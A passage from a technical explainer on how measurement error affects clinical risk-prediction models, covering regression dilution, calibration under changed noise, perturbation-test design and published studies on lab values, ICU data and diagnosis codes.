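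A ratio can also be less reliable than the measurements it is calculated from. Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, simulated errors in self-reported height and weight, then used those values to calculate body-mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared). When height and weight each had a reliability ratio of 0.8, the standard deviations they report for women's BMI imply a reliability ratio of 0.74. Taller people tend to weigh more, so dividing by height squared removes some of the true differences in weight, while the independent errors in height and weight both remain.

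An indicator of whether staff ordered a test can make the predicted risk jump. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so a network may learn that the order itself predicts a worse outcome. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) calls this selective measurement, where the decision to record a value depends on the patient's characteristics or disease. If the indicator adds 0.5 to the logit, our patient's risk jumps from 18% to 27% as soon as the test appears in the record, whatever its result. A missing or late entry has the opposite effect.

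Such a jump may be the wrong size in another hospital. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may work for new patient populations but fail under new measurement practices. If a hospital measures lactate in everyone on admission, the presence of a result is weak evidence of how worried the doctors were.

### Why noisy training data flatten the slope

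Input noise in the training data also has an opposing effect, called regression dilution or attenuation. Noise spreads the recorded values out horizontally without changing the outcomes, so the best-fitting line through them is flatter than the line through the true values. In a linear regression with one input, the fitted slope is on average

fitted slope = true slope × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

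The fraction is the reliability ratio. With a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, it is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so a true slope of 1 becomes 0.8. The noise in the table above has an SD of 0.25, half the SD in this example, which gives a ratio of 0.94.

In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) tested whether neural networks have the same problem. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 points from the line y = 2x, after adding noise to x. When the noise was as large as the true variation, the network's predictions rose only about half as fast as the true outcomes. With a third as much noise, they rose about 90% as fast. The network matched linear regression at every noise level, and penalizing large weights did not change this. In linear regression, more training data does not help either, because the extra points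 are just as noisy.

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), the first paper in the series, fitted curves as well as straight lines, which are an easy case. When the noise was larger than the true variation, the flattening was stronger than the approximate formula predicted. The formula is also only approximate for a risk model, because the logistic curve adds a little flattening.

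Noise can flatten and steepen the same network. Dilution flattens the overall trend across many patients, while fitting individual cases creates steep stretches around that trend. Ting measured the slope of the predictions against the true outcomes over the whole test set, so his result doesn't rule out steep stretches between neighbouring points.

Dilution should dominate when there are many patients for each pattern that the network can represent and when training stops before the network fits individual cases. Steep slopes are more likely with few patients, many inputs and long training. An accurate derived feature can also rightly have a steep slope, because a real rise in creatinine, for example, indicates higher risk. The first-order rule uses the slope at the patient's own values, so a developer can't assume that a flat overall trend means a stable prediction.

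When a model has several inputs, noise in one can increase the slope of another. If two inputs carry much the same information, training shifts weight to the cleaner one. This is mostly desirable, but we can't use an input's reliability ratio to predict how much its slope will shrink in a model with 50 other inputs.

### Three effects called bias

Ting calls the flattening "attenuation bias". Papers on input noise also use "bias" for a shift in the average predicted risk and for miscalibration, and a model can have one of these problems without the others.

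**The shift in average risk** comes from the curve that converts logits to risks. Below 50% the curve bends upwards, so an error that raises the logit changes the risk more than an equal error that lowers it. The average risk therefore rises, even though the errors average zero. The rise is approximately

½ × noise variance × second derivative of the risk

The second derivative of the risk p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is 0.094 at a risk of 18%. The steep model's logit has a variance of 0.75² = 0.56. The average risk rises by about half the product of these two numbers, or 0.027, which takes it from 18% to almost 21%. An exact calculation gives 20.4%. For the shallow model, the rise is only 0.2 percentage points. Above a risk of 50%, noise lowers the average because the curve bends the other way.

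Rosella and colleagues found this shift in a logistic regression that uses BMI to predict diabetes within ten years. With the largest random errors in height and weight, the average predicted risk rose by 0.99 percentage points in men and 0.89 in women, although they had expected it to stay the same. The increase in men amounted to 90 extra predicted cases among 9,177 men. The AUROC changed much more, falling from 0.69 to 0.55 in men, but it fell by less than 0.02 when the reliability ratios of height and weight were above 0.8.

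Systematic errors had the opposite pattern in the same study. When everyone understated their weight by 3 kg, the average predicted risk in men was 1.43 percentage points too low, but the AUROC hardly changed because the ranking of patients by risk stayed almost the same.

Miscalibration depends on whether the noise is the same in training and in use. Suppose the true slope is 1 and recorded values have a reliability ratio of 0.8 in both settings, so the model learns a slope of about 0.8. Among patients whose recorded value is two standard units above average, the true values average only 1.6, because part of such a high reading is usually noise. The model adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the logit, about as much as the true relation adds for a true value of 1.6. Its predictions are therefore right on average for these patients, although its slope is too flat for true values.

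Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, make the same distinction between predicting an outcome from the recorded value and from the true one. In the case of a risk, their formula amounts to

risk given the recorded value = ∫ (risk given true value x) × (density of x given the recorded value) dx

We average the risk over all the true values that could have produced the reading. A network trained on enough equally noisy data can learn this average directly, without an estimate of how large the noise is. Its average predicted risk will also be right, because training already accounts for the shift caused by the curve. Jiang and Ma object that this approach ignores what is known about how the true value affects the outcome. Using that knowledge improved the predictions substantially in their simulations, and it matters most when data are scarce.

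An errors-in-variables network, such as the one in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (Martin and Elster, 2021), treats the true inputs as unknown and is designed to estimate how they relate to the outcome. This relation is steeper than the one between noisy readings and the outcome. If we put a noisy reading straight into it, without averaging over the possible true values, the predicted risk will be too extreme.

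The flattened model also mispredicts when the noise changes. In a hospital with no measurement noise, a reading of 2 means a true value of 2, so the logit should rise by 2.0, but the model adds only 1.6. In a hospital with a noise variance of 1, the reliability ratio is 0.5 and the true values behind a reading of 2 average 1.0, so adding 1.6 is too much. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* uses the term "predictor measurement heterogeneity" for differences in measurement that affect performance in this way.

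Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated such changes for logistic regressions, with 2,000 patients for development and 2,000 for validation. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predicted logits are spread out correctly, below 1 if they are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close together. In the models with one input, purely random noise gave these results:

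| Noise in use, compared with development | AUROC at development | AUROC in use | Median calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Larger | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Smaller | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.1 |

The last row shows why more careful measurement can make predictions worse. The model ranked patients better, but its risks were far too close to the average. These were large changes, with the noise SD rising or falling by a factor of two or four. For smaller changes, dividing the reliability ratio in use by the ratio at development gives a reasonable estimate of the calibration slope. This estimate is 1.25 for the noise-free hospital above and 0.63 for the noisy one.

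Noise can also depend on the outcome, for example if staff measure patients more carefully when they suspect an illness. In one of Luijken and colleagues' simulations, patients with the outcome had noisier measurements than other patients when the model was developed but not when it was used, and the calibration slope was 1.86. A single noise estimate for all patients would miss this dependence on the outcome.

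Calibration also applies only to groups of patients. Among patients with a recorded value of 2, some have a true value of 1 and others 2.2, but a calibrated model gives them all the same risk. A second measurement would still move the predicted risk of many of them across a nearby threshold.

### Random and worst-case errors

So far the errors have been random. The Lipschitz constant and adversarial attacks concern the worst possible error. When a model has many inputs, that error moves the predicted risk much more than a random error of the same size.

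Suppose a model has 100 inputs, a linear logit and a gradient of length 0.8. Each input has independent noise with an SD of 0.25 standard units, so the total size of a typical error is 0.25 × √100 = 2.5. The worst error of this size points exactly along the gradient and moves the logit by 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0, which would raise our patient's risk from 18% to 62%. A random error of the same size mostly points in directions that have little effect on the output, and its effects through different inputs partly cancel. It moves the logit by an SD of only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, a tenth as much. With d inputs, the worst error moves the logit √d times as much as the SD from random error, or about 7 times as much for the 51 inputs of the kidney models.

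*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a version of this result for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat around the case being classified. Their measurements on deep image classifiers agreed well with the theory. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports a gap of the same order for a deep network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A clinical network with sharp jumps, for instance from test-order indicators, may not have a boundary that flat.

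The factor of √d also depends on the error being equally likely to point in any direction. If almost all the noise is in one of 100 inputs, the other 99 do not reduce its effect. Fawzi and colleagues studied a case between random and worst-case error, the worst error within a random subset of m directions. Such an error needs to be only about √(d/m) times as large as the overall worst one to change the classification. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, however many inputs there are.

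Clinical errors often shift inputs in a few fixed directions. Suppose damage to a blood sample raises the measured levels of potassium and four enzymes by 0.5 standard units each, and the network has a slope of 0.3 for all five. Together, these changes add 0.75 to the logit and raise the patient's predicted risk from 18% to 32%. Independent errors with an SD of 0.5 in the same five inputs would move the logit by an SD of only 0.34. The damage is accidental, but it raises the logit as much as any error of the same overall size in those five inputs could.

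## Testing a trained model with simulated error

In a perturbation test, the developer adds simulated errors to patients' data, runs the trained model on the altered data and compares the new outputs with the originals. Unlike the first-order rule, the test does not assume that the network's slope stays about the same over the range of likely errors. Healthcare researchers study robustness to altered input more than any other kind. It accounts for 27% of the 526 combinations of specialty, data, model and robustness concept that Balendran and colleagues extracted from the literature.

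### The procedure

1. Fix the error model before looking at any results. For each input, write down the size and shape of the error and which errors occur together. The program should draw random error anew for every sample, but an analyser's systematic error only once for all its results.
2. Alter the raw values, in their original units, before any scaling, filling of gaps or feature construction.
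3. Recompute everything derived from the raw values, such as changes, ratios and daily maxima.
4. Draw many altered versions of each patient, for example 1,000.
5. For each patient, record the spread of the predicted risk and the re-measurement flip rate, which is the share of draws that change the recommendation. For the whole test set, record the calibration and the AUROC.
6. Report two groups separately: patients near the decision threshold, and the tenth of patients with the highest flip rates.

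The data preparation for some intensive care models shows why steps 2 and 3 come in this order. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) fill a gap in a patient's data with the most recent observation. If one heart rate fills the next five hours, any error in it is repeated in every copy. Adding noise after filling the gap would instead give each copy its own error, and these errors would partly cancel out.

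For their simpler models, Pias and colleagues also summarise 17 clinical variables over 48 hours as 714 features, including minima and maxima. Random noise in the readings biases the maximum upward. If a patient's heart rate never changed, the highest of 48 independent noisy readings would be about 2.2 noise standard deviations too high on average. A developer who added noise directly to the 714 features would miss this bias.

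More draws give a more precise estimate of the flip rate. A flip rate r estimated from N draws has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/N). For a flip rate of 0.26 and 1,000 draws, this is about 0.014, so the true rate is probably between 0.23 and 0.29. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.044. If a recommendation never changes in 1,000 draws, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

Estimating an average over thousands of patients takes fewer draws per patient than estimating the flip rate of the worst tenth. Suppose every patient has a true flip rate of 5% and the developer makes only 20 draws for each. The tenth of patients with the highest observed rates will then average about 15% by chance. To avoid this, the developer can choose the worst tenth with one set of draws and measure their flip rate with a fresh set.

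Step 6 is needed because most patients are usually far from the threshold. If 5% of patients are near it, with a flip rate of 30%, and the rest have a rate of 0.1%, the overall rate is only 1.6%. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) use the term "instance robustness" for consistency in individual cases and consider it important wherever every case has to meet a minimum standard.

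### Recorded values are already noisy

Adding noise to the recorded value is a common but mistaken way to simulate a second measurement. The recorded value already contains an error, so the simulated value contains two, while a real second measurement would contain only one.

A better draw starts by estimating the true value. Suppose that true values in a group of patients are Gaussian with mean μ and variance τ², and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The reliability ratio λ is τ²/(τ² + σ²). Part of an unusually high reading is probably noise, so the average true value among patients with a recorded value of w is μ + λ(w − μ).

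These patients' true values still differ. The reading explains a share λ of the true variance, which leaves τ²(1 − λ), and this equals λσ². A second measurement adds a fresh error with variance σ². The simulated second measurement should therefore come from a Gaussian with

mean = μ + λ(w − μ)

variance = λσ² + σ² = (1 + λ)σ²

The difference can be large. Among the haemodialysis patients studied by Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues, potassium averaged about 4.8 mmol/L, with a noise SD of 0.36 and a reliability ratio of about 0.55. Suppose one such patient has a reading of 5.8 and, with all other inputs fixed, the model recommends action when potassium is above 5.5.

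| | Noise added to the reading | Re-measurement draw |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the simulated values | 5.8 mmol/L | 5.35 mmol/L |
| SD of the simulated values | 0.36 mmol/L | 0.45 mmol/L |
| Re-measurement flip rate | 20% | 63% |

A second sample taken in another week would be more likely to reverse the recommendation than to confirm it, although simply adding noise makes the recommendation look fairly stable. For creatinine on a ward where the reliability ratio is 0.99, the mean predicted for a second measurement hardly differs from the first measurement, but the SD is still about 1.4 times the noise SD.

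The mean and the ratio must come from patients like the one being tested. With the healthy population's mean of 4.3 and ratio of 0.25, the draws for this dialysis patient would centre on 4.7, which is far too low. If the patient has many earlier readings, it is better to use their own average than the group's. Skewed values need the same calculation on their logarithms.

For several inputs, the ratio becomes a matrix, Λ = T(T + Σ)⁻¹, where T and Σ are the covariance matrices of the true values and the noise. The draws then have mean μ + Λ(w − μ) and covariance (I + Λ)Σ, where I is the identity matrix. The developer can easily check the program, because the redrawn values should have about the same mean and SD across all patients as the recorded ones. If the developer has only added noise to the recorded values, the SD will be larger.

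The AUROC and calibration need a different way of drawing values, because the formula above uses the reading but not the outcome. Its redrawn values are less closely related to the outcome than real second measurements would be, so the AUROC comes out too low. The scores on the unaltered test set already include the effect of ordinary noise. To find out how the model would perform in a hospital with noisier measurements, the developer should add only the extra noise to the recorded values and report that it is on top of the ordinary noise.

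### One input, all inputs or the worst error

The developer must also decide which inputs to alter together. For example, a model's logit might rise by 5 for each mg/dL of today's creatinine and fall by 5 for each mg/dL of yesterday's, so creatinine affects the predicted risk only through its change between the two days. Each reading has noise with an SD of 0.05 mg/dL.

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic models, recommends adding noise to one input at a time while holding all others constant. The developer recalculates measures such as accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alerts that are correct, at rising noise levels. The robustness threshold is the largest noise level at which performance stays acceptable, for example with a fall of less than 5% in F1.

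This test shows which measurement is most worth improving. In the creatinine model, noise in either reading alone gives the logit an SD of 0.25. But the test can mislead when errors occur together. If the analyser reads 0.1 mg/dL too high on both days, the errors cancel and the logit doesn't change, whereas an error of 0.1 mg/dL in only one reading changes it by 0.5.

To estimate how often recommendations would change in ordinary use, the developer has to add noise to all inputs at once, with realistic correlations between the errors. In the example, independent noise in both readings gives the logit an SD of 0.35. Repeating the test without the noise in one input at a time shows how much each input contributes to the total.

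A worst-case search looks for the most damaging error within a size limit. The two independent errors have a typical total size of 0.07 mg/dL. The worst error of that size makes one reading too high and the other too low, and moves the logit by 0.5. This kind of search is useful for finding an upper limit or a weak spot in the network, and for defending against attackers. Xian and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee realistic examples in practice, and they prefer to start from errors likely in the task, such as typing mistakes or common scanner artefacts.

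*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) points out that requiring the decision to stay the same for every error within the limit is also usually too strict for random noise. Its method uses samples of the noise to certify that a network keeps its classification. The method works for any known noise distribution but assumes the patient's starting value is known, so a clinical test should use the distribution of the re-measurement draw.

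Few developers run any of these tests on foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that about 31% had no robustness assessment. For another third, the evidence of robustness was similar performance across several datasets. This is weak evidence about measurement error, because the datasets may all be equally noisy.

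### The robustness measure ρ

Levene and Harris condense a perturbation test into one number, ρ(σ, α, NN). NN is the trained network, σ is the noise SD in standard units, and α is a small probability, 0.05 in their experiments. The measure starts from the mean squared error on n cases with noise ε added to the inputs:

MSE_ε = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − NN(xᵢ + ε))²

For classification, they replace this with the Brier score. With a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, it is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. Then ρ is the smallest number θ for which

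P(MSE_ε ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, the error on the noisy test set therefore stays at or below ρ with a probability of at least 95%.

Levene and Harris approximate ρ by Monte Carlo simulation, which requires only the network's outputs. They repeatedly add noise to the numeric inputs of all patients, calculate the error over the whole test set each time, and then sort the errors. With 1,000 repetitions, ρ is the 950th smallest error. They round the altered values of inputs that take only whole numbers and leave categories such as sex unchanged.

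A "robustness curve" plots ρ divided by the noise-free error as σ rises from 0 to 1. For a small network that detects heart disease from 28 inputs, this ratio was 1.18 at σ = 0.16 and 1.94 at σ = 1. For a breast cancer network, the ratio reached 2 at σ = 0.30, and the fitted curve gives about 5.2 at σ = 1.

Noise at σ = 1 raises the error by about 0.09 in the breast cancer network and 0.10 in the heart network. The ratio of noisy to noise-free error makes the breast cancer network look much more fragile, mainly because its noise-free error is lower (0.020 compared with 0.106). It is therefore better to report both errors as well as their ratio.

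For clinical use, ρ has two larger weaknesses. It applies the same σ to every input, whereas real noise is about 0.1 standard units for the ward creatinine above and 0.67 for the dialysis patients' potassium. It also averages over all patients before taking the 95% limit. In a test set of thousands, that average barely changes between repetitions, so ρ is close to the mean error and does not measure the error for the worst-affected patients.

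Levene and Harris also define a measure that compares NN(xᵢ + ε) with NN(xᵢ) instead of with the outcome. The measure is more relevant to re-measurement and does not require known outcomes. Its square root is the typical change in predicted risk.

### Why the AUROC can stay still while recommendations flip

In this invented example, the hospital measures six patients twice, and the decision threshold is 20%.

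| Patient | Outcome occurs | First risk | Second risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 45% | 43% | alert both times |
| B | yes | 23% | 19% | alert, then none |
| C | yes | 18% | 22% | none, then alert |
| D | no | 21% | 18% | alert, then none |
| E | no | 19% | 23% | none, then alert |
| F | no | 8% | 9% | none both times |

Four of the six patients get a different recommendation the second time, but the performance metrics change little or not at all. Of the nine possible pairs of one patient who has the outcome and one who does not, the model ranks seven correctly both times, so the AUROC stays at 0.78. It also raises three alerts each time, two of them correct, so the true positive rate and the F1 score do not change. The Brier score rises only from 0.276 to 0.280.

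The same thing happens in large groups. If both rounds of measurements are equally noisy, the second is as informative as the first, so we should expect the same AUROC however large the noise is. A stable AUROC between rounds is therefore no evidence that individual recommendations are stable. Extra noise does lower the AUROC, but often only slightly, because most pairs of patients have risks too far apart for small errors to reverse their order.

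### Whether the risk rises when it should

A model that gave every patient a risk of 15% would pass any noise test with a flip rate of zero. Testing must therefore also check that the predicted risk rises when a patient really deteriorates. Pias and colleagues call this "responsiveness", the ability to react to substantial changes in the inputs.

Pias and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data, mainly on a dataset of 21,139 stays. To build test cases, they took records of survivors with healthy vital signs and moved one or more values into a dangerous range. Most of the 177,507 cases came from only five of these records. The models should have given each dangerous case a risk above the alert threshold, which was 0.22 for one of the networks. The researchers report that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries overall.

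The next table shows the share of dangerous cases that three of the models recognised. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a time series step by step. A channel-wise LSTM first processes each variable separately.

| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

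The channel-wise network predicted an average risk of only 0.05 for very fast breathing. Its predictions barely changed with abnormal glucose or low oxygen saturation. A transformer, a newer type of network, did better than the LSTM but still missed critically slow breathing and high fever. The logistic regression predicted a *lower* risk when six vital signs were dangerously high at once. Retraining the LSTM with extra synthetic deaths did not solve the problem.

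A network can be both unresponsive and unstable. Pias and colleagues also varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores consciousness from a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses. The channel-wise network gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with the worst motor score and 0.58 to one with the same eye and verbal responses but a motor score two points better. One wrong entry in this field could therefore change the recommendation, and the network could miss a real deterioration.

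The 66% is probably not a good estimate of how many real patients such models would miss. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and Pias and colleagues labelled the rest as deaths because the values were in a dangerous range. Many real patients with one dangerous value survive, partly because staff treat them, so a predicted risk below 0.22 is not always wrong. One vital sign also rarely stays critical for two days while all the others remain healthy. But these objections don't explain why a predicted risk would fall as a patient gets worse.

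The comparison between models also needs care, because Pias and colleagues made the 12 further cases by following the LSTM's own gradient from a healthy record towards its decision boundary. The LSTM recognised eight of these cases, and the other two models recognised four each. The LSTM's average risks for the cases it recognised were only 0.22 to 0.23, as we would expect from cases designed to end up near its boundary. A developer could test the models more fairly by comparing their predictions for real patients before and after their condition worsened.

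Pias and colleagues warn that training for a low Lipschitz constant may make a model even less responsive. One check is to divide the logit's rise during a real deterioration by the SD that noise produces in the logit. In the opening creatinine example, a true rise of 0.5 mg/dL adds 0.95 to the logit, about 10 times the SD from noise. Halving the slope halves both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio improves only if the model's response to noise shrinks by a larger proportion than its response to illness, for example because the model combines several readings.

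### Signs of a faulty test

An **inert setting** is one that has no effect on the results. If the flip rate is identical at noise levels of 1% and 10%, the program may be altering a copy of the data that the model never receives, or the model may be using features stored before the change. Very large noise should ruin the predictions. If adding that much noise to an input still has no effect, either the model doesn't use that input or the test is broken.

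Setting the noise to zero should reproduce the original predictions exactly. If it doesn't, the network may still contain a random step meant only for training. Levene and Harris list a ratio of 0.88 for the breast cancer network at σ = 0, where it must be 1 by definition. The discrepancy may come from their curve fitting, but it means the curve is unreliable at low noise, where many clinical errors lie.

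Adding noise in the wrong units can make the simulated error far too large or too small. Suppose heart rates on a ward have an SD of 15 beats per minute and the device error has an SD of 3. If the developer scales the heart rates to standard units and then adds noise with an SD of 3, the simulated error has an SD of 45 beats per minute instead of 3. The developer could detect this mistake by converting some altered inputs back to their original units and comparing them with the recorded values.

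Many tests use error levels that don't come from clinical data, such as 10% noise in every input. For sodium, 10% is 14 mmol/L, about 20 times the normal biological variation. For C-reactive protein, 10% is less than a third of the normal biological variation. A plot of performance against noise level is still useful if the developer marks each input's measured error on it, because a sharp fall in performance matters much less if it begins at ten times that error.

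## What tests on laboratory values and records have found

Simulated errors in laboratory values and records have had effects ranging from changing AUROC by less than 0.0005 to reversing more than half of a network's predictions. The models tested range from logistic regression to deep networks, and the simulated errors differ even more.

### Errors in measured values

Campagner and colleagues tested seven models that diagnose COVID-19 from 18 routine blood measurements, age and sex. They left out deep networks because these need more tuning and often do worse than other models on this kind of tabular data. The data came from 1,422 patients who arrived at Italian emergency departments between February and May 2020, 53% of whom were infected.

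The researchers trained each model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the remaining third twice, first with the recorded values and then with Gaussian noise added to simulate analytical and biological variation. They repeated this for 100 random splits of the patients. On the recorded values, the best models were a random forest and ExtraTrees, which both combine many decision trees. Both reached an AUROC of 0.87 and classified 80% of patients correctly. On the noisy values, the best AUROC was 0.69, from a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two groups with a curved boundary.

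The AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.69 therefore belong to different models. The SVM's AUROC fell by 0.12, from about 0.81 to 0.69. Each of the two tree models must have lost at least 0.18, since neither beat the SVM on the noisy values. The SVM's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points to about 50%, which is no better than classifying every patient as infected.

These falls are surprisingly large for the amount of noise. For an uninfected patient with average values, the published coefficients of variation (CVs) imply noise of 0.06 standard units for creatinine and 0.2 for white cells. The noise is about 0.2 or less for 15 of the 18 measurements. The main exceptions are calcium, at 0.45, and the percentage of neutrophils (a type of white cell), at 0.8.

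The next table shows roughly how much noise in a model's scores lowers an AUROC of 0.87. The calculation assumes that the scores are Gaussian with the same SD among infected and uninfected patients, and that the decision threshold lies midway between the two groups' mean scores. The first column gives the SD of the noise as a multiple of the SD within each group.

| Noise in the score | AUROC | Patients whose classification changes |
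|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 31% |

To lower the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.69, noise would have to move the score by about twice the score's ordinary spread within each group. But the noise in most inputs was a small fraction of their own spread, so either the tree models are very sensitive to small changes or something is wrong with the test.

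Some evidence suggests that the problem lies in the models. A boosted-tree model that Campagner and colleagues trained on similarly altered data still reached 0.86 on noisy test values, so the noise hadn't destroyed the information in the blood tests. They also used a standard software library's default settings, except for limiting the depth of two tree models. Careful tuning might have produced models whose predictions change less when the inputs change slightly.

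But the test adds noise to values that are already noisy. It therefore shows how the predicted risk might change if measurements became noisier than they were during training, and it exaggerates how much the risk would change if the same measurements were repeated.

The formula for the noise may also have affected the results, because it puts a standard deviation where a variance belongs. If the program followed it literally, the noise in an uninfected patient's calcium would have an SD of 0.28 mmol/L instead of 0.08. That is 1.6 standard units, enough to obscure the real differences between patients. The noise in the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase would be less than a quarter of the right amount.

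The noise estimates for infected patients are doubtful for a different reason. Campagner and colleagues based them on 1,104 people with COVID-19, using measurements from up to 31 days in hospital. Changes during the illness should have raised the estimates, yet the biological CV is lower than in healthy people for 16 of the 18 measurements. The biological CV for the percentage of neutrophils is 1.4% in infected patients and 14.6% in healthy people. It's hard to believe that this percentage would be ten times as steady during an acute infection, so we can't tell whether the simulated noise was too large or too small.

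The simulation also adds very different amounts of noise to the two groups. At the average neutrophil percentage, the noise has an SD of 10.8 percentage points for an uninfected patient and 2.4 for an infected one. This may help to explain why the SVM's accuracy was 50%. Under the table's assumptions, a model with an AUROC of 0.69 and a well-placed threshold should classify about 64% of patients correctly. The shortfall suggests that the noise pushed many patients to the same side of the threshold, perhaps because it scattered the uninfected patients into regions where the SVM predicts infection.

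Campagner and colleagues checked whether their noise was realistic by comparing the distributions of four important measurements before and after adding it, and found no significant difference. This is a weak check because it doesn't measure how each patient's values changed. Shuffling the white-cell counts among patients would leave the distribution the same but make the counts useless for diagnosis.

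Systematic error had a much smaller effect in a study of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, Yesil, Talli and colleagues trained an SVM on blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation, from 104 outpatients and 107 patients on wards for acute inflammatory conditions. They then shifted the values by amounts that laboratory quality standards allow, up to 7.7% for white cells, 6.7% for platelets and 31.6% for the sedimentation rate.

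| Systematic error | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.906 |
| White cells 5.1% too low | 0.904 |
| Platelets 6.7% too low | 0.898 |
| Sedimentation rate 31.6% too high | 0.895 |
| Worst of the 26 conditions | 0.878 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 211 people the study could easily have missed a real one. The 95% interval was 0.806 to 0.987 for the original AUROC and 0.759 to 0.966 for the worst condition. The model's task was probably also easy, because outpatients differ more from acutely inflamed patients than the uncertain cases on a ward differ from each other.

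The AUROC is also a poor measure of systematic error, which can change alerts without changing how patients are ranked. If a model alerted whenever the white-cell count exceeded 12 billion cells per litre and the analyser read 7.7% too high, the model would alert for everyone with a true count above 11.1 billion.

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, tested a deep network that predicts death within 30 days from data collected in the first six hours of intensive care. Its developers used data from 65,366 patients and kept 9,806 for the final test. The full version combines the structured record, radiology reports, and the measurements and printed statements from electrocardiogram (ECG) machines. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 standard units to the ECG measurements, the AUROC stayed within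 0.0005 of its original 0.8969.

The network tolerated this noise because it hardly used the ECG. Removing both the ECG and the reports changed the AUROC by only 0.0004. Heart rate was the ECG measurement with the most influence on the prediction, and it ranked 597th among all 1,827 inputs. Ismukhamedova and colleagues think the structured record already contained much of the same information. Only 2,130 of the 9,806 test patients had an ECG in the six-hour window, so the noise couldn't affect the other 78%.

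The test therefore provides no evidence that the network would tolerate errors in the inputs it relies on, such as the patient's responses on the Glasgow Coma Scale, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Replacing the 100 most influential inputs with their average values changed the predicted risks more than six times as much as replacing 100 randomly chosen ones.

### Errors in codes, times and missing values

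Wrong diagnosis codes can weaken a model even when they make up only a few per cent of the entries. In *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025) predicted dementia in 6,794 people aged 55 or older from the US research programme All of Us, half of whom had a dementia diagnosis. The inputs were groups of earlier diagnoses, each coded as present or absent. They used a logistic regression, a linear SVM and boosted decision trees, none of which is a deep model.

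Khademi and colleagues changed between 5% and 30% of the entries in three ways. They flipped entries completely at random, flipped them mainly in patients with many other diagnoses, or only changed absent diagnoses to present. AUROC and accuracy fell as the errors increased, for every model and type of error.

The logistic regression's ten largest coefficients averaged 0.75 in the original data, 0.24 with 5% random errors and 0.07 with 30%. The coefficient for tuberculosis fell from 0.83 to 0.05 at the lowest error level. Chance had probably inflated some of these coefficients in the original data, but they shrank mainly because random flips create more false cases of a rare diagnosis than there are true ones.

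Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have had tuberculosis. Flipping 5% of the entries removes the diagnosis from five of them and adds it to 495 people who never had it. The records then list 590 patients with tuberculosis, only 16% of whom had the disease, so the code is of little use for prediction.

The third type of error only adds diagnoses, whereas real coders more often leave them out. They are very unlikely to record tuberculosis for one healthy person in 20. A more realistic simulation would remove existing codes at a rate taken from an audit, and the tuberculosis code would probably keep much more of its value.

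The researchers also refitted the models to each noisy dataset, so their results show how errors in records weaken what a model can learn. This is the same flattening that regression dilution causes with continuous inputs. We can't tell from these results how a model that was already trained would respond if a coder left a diagnosis out of one patient's record.

Mistakes in handling missing values can do more damage than any of the simulated measurement errors in the intensive care study. Ismukhamedova and colleagues applied their network without retraining to 138,868 patients in eICU, a database from 208 US hospitals. They could reconstruct only 18.4% of the network's inputs, so they filled in the rest. The AUROC was 0.727 when they filled gaps with the training average in both the training data and the eICU data, but 0.594 when they used zeros in the training data and averages in the eICU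 data.

Calibration worsened even more. The average predicted risk was about two percentage points above the observed death rate of 9.2% with the matching rule, but almost 33 points above it, at about 42%, with the mismatched rule. The mismatch would have made the predictions too inaccurate to use even if every measurement had been correct.

A network can also learn from how often staff take a measurement. Ismukhamedova and colleagues fitted a linear model using only the number of times staff recorded each item in the first six hours, without the values, and it reached an AUROC of 0.79. An incomplete record or a change in charting habits would alter these counts even if the patients stayed the same.

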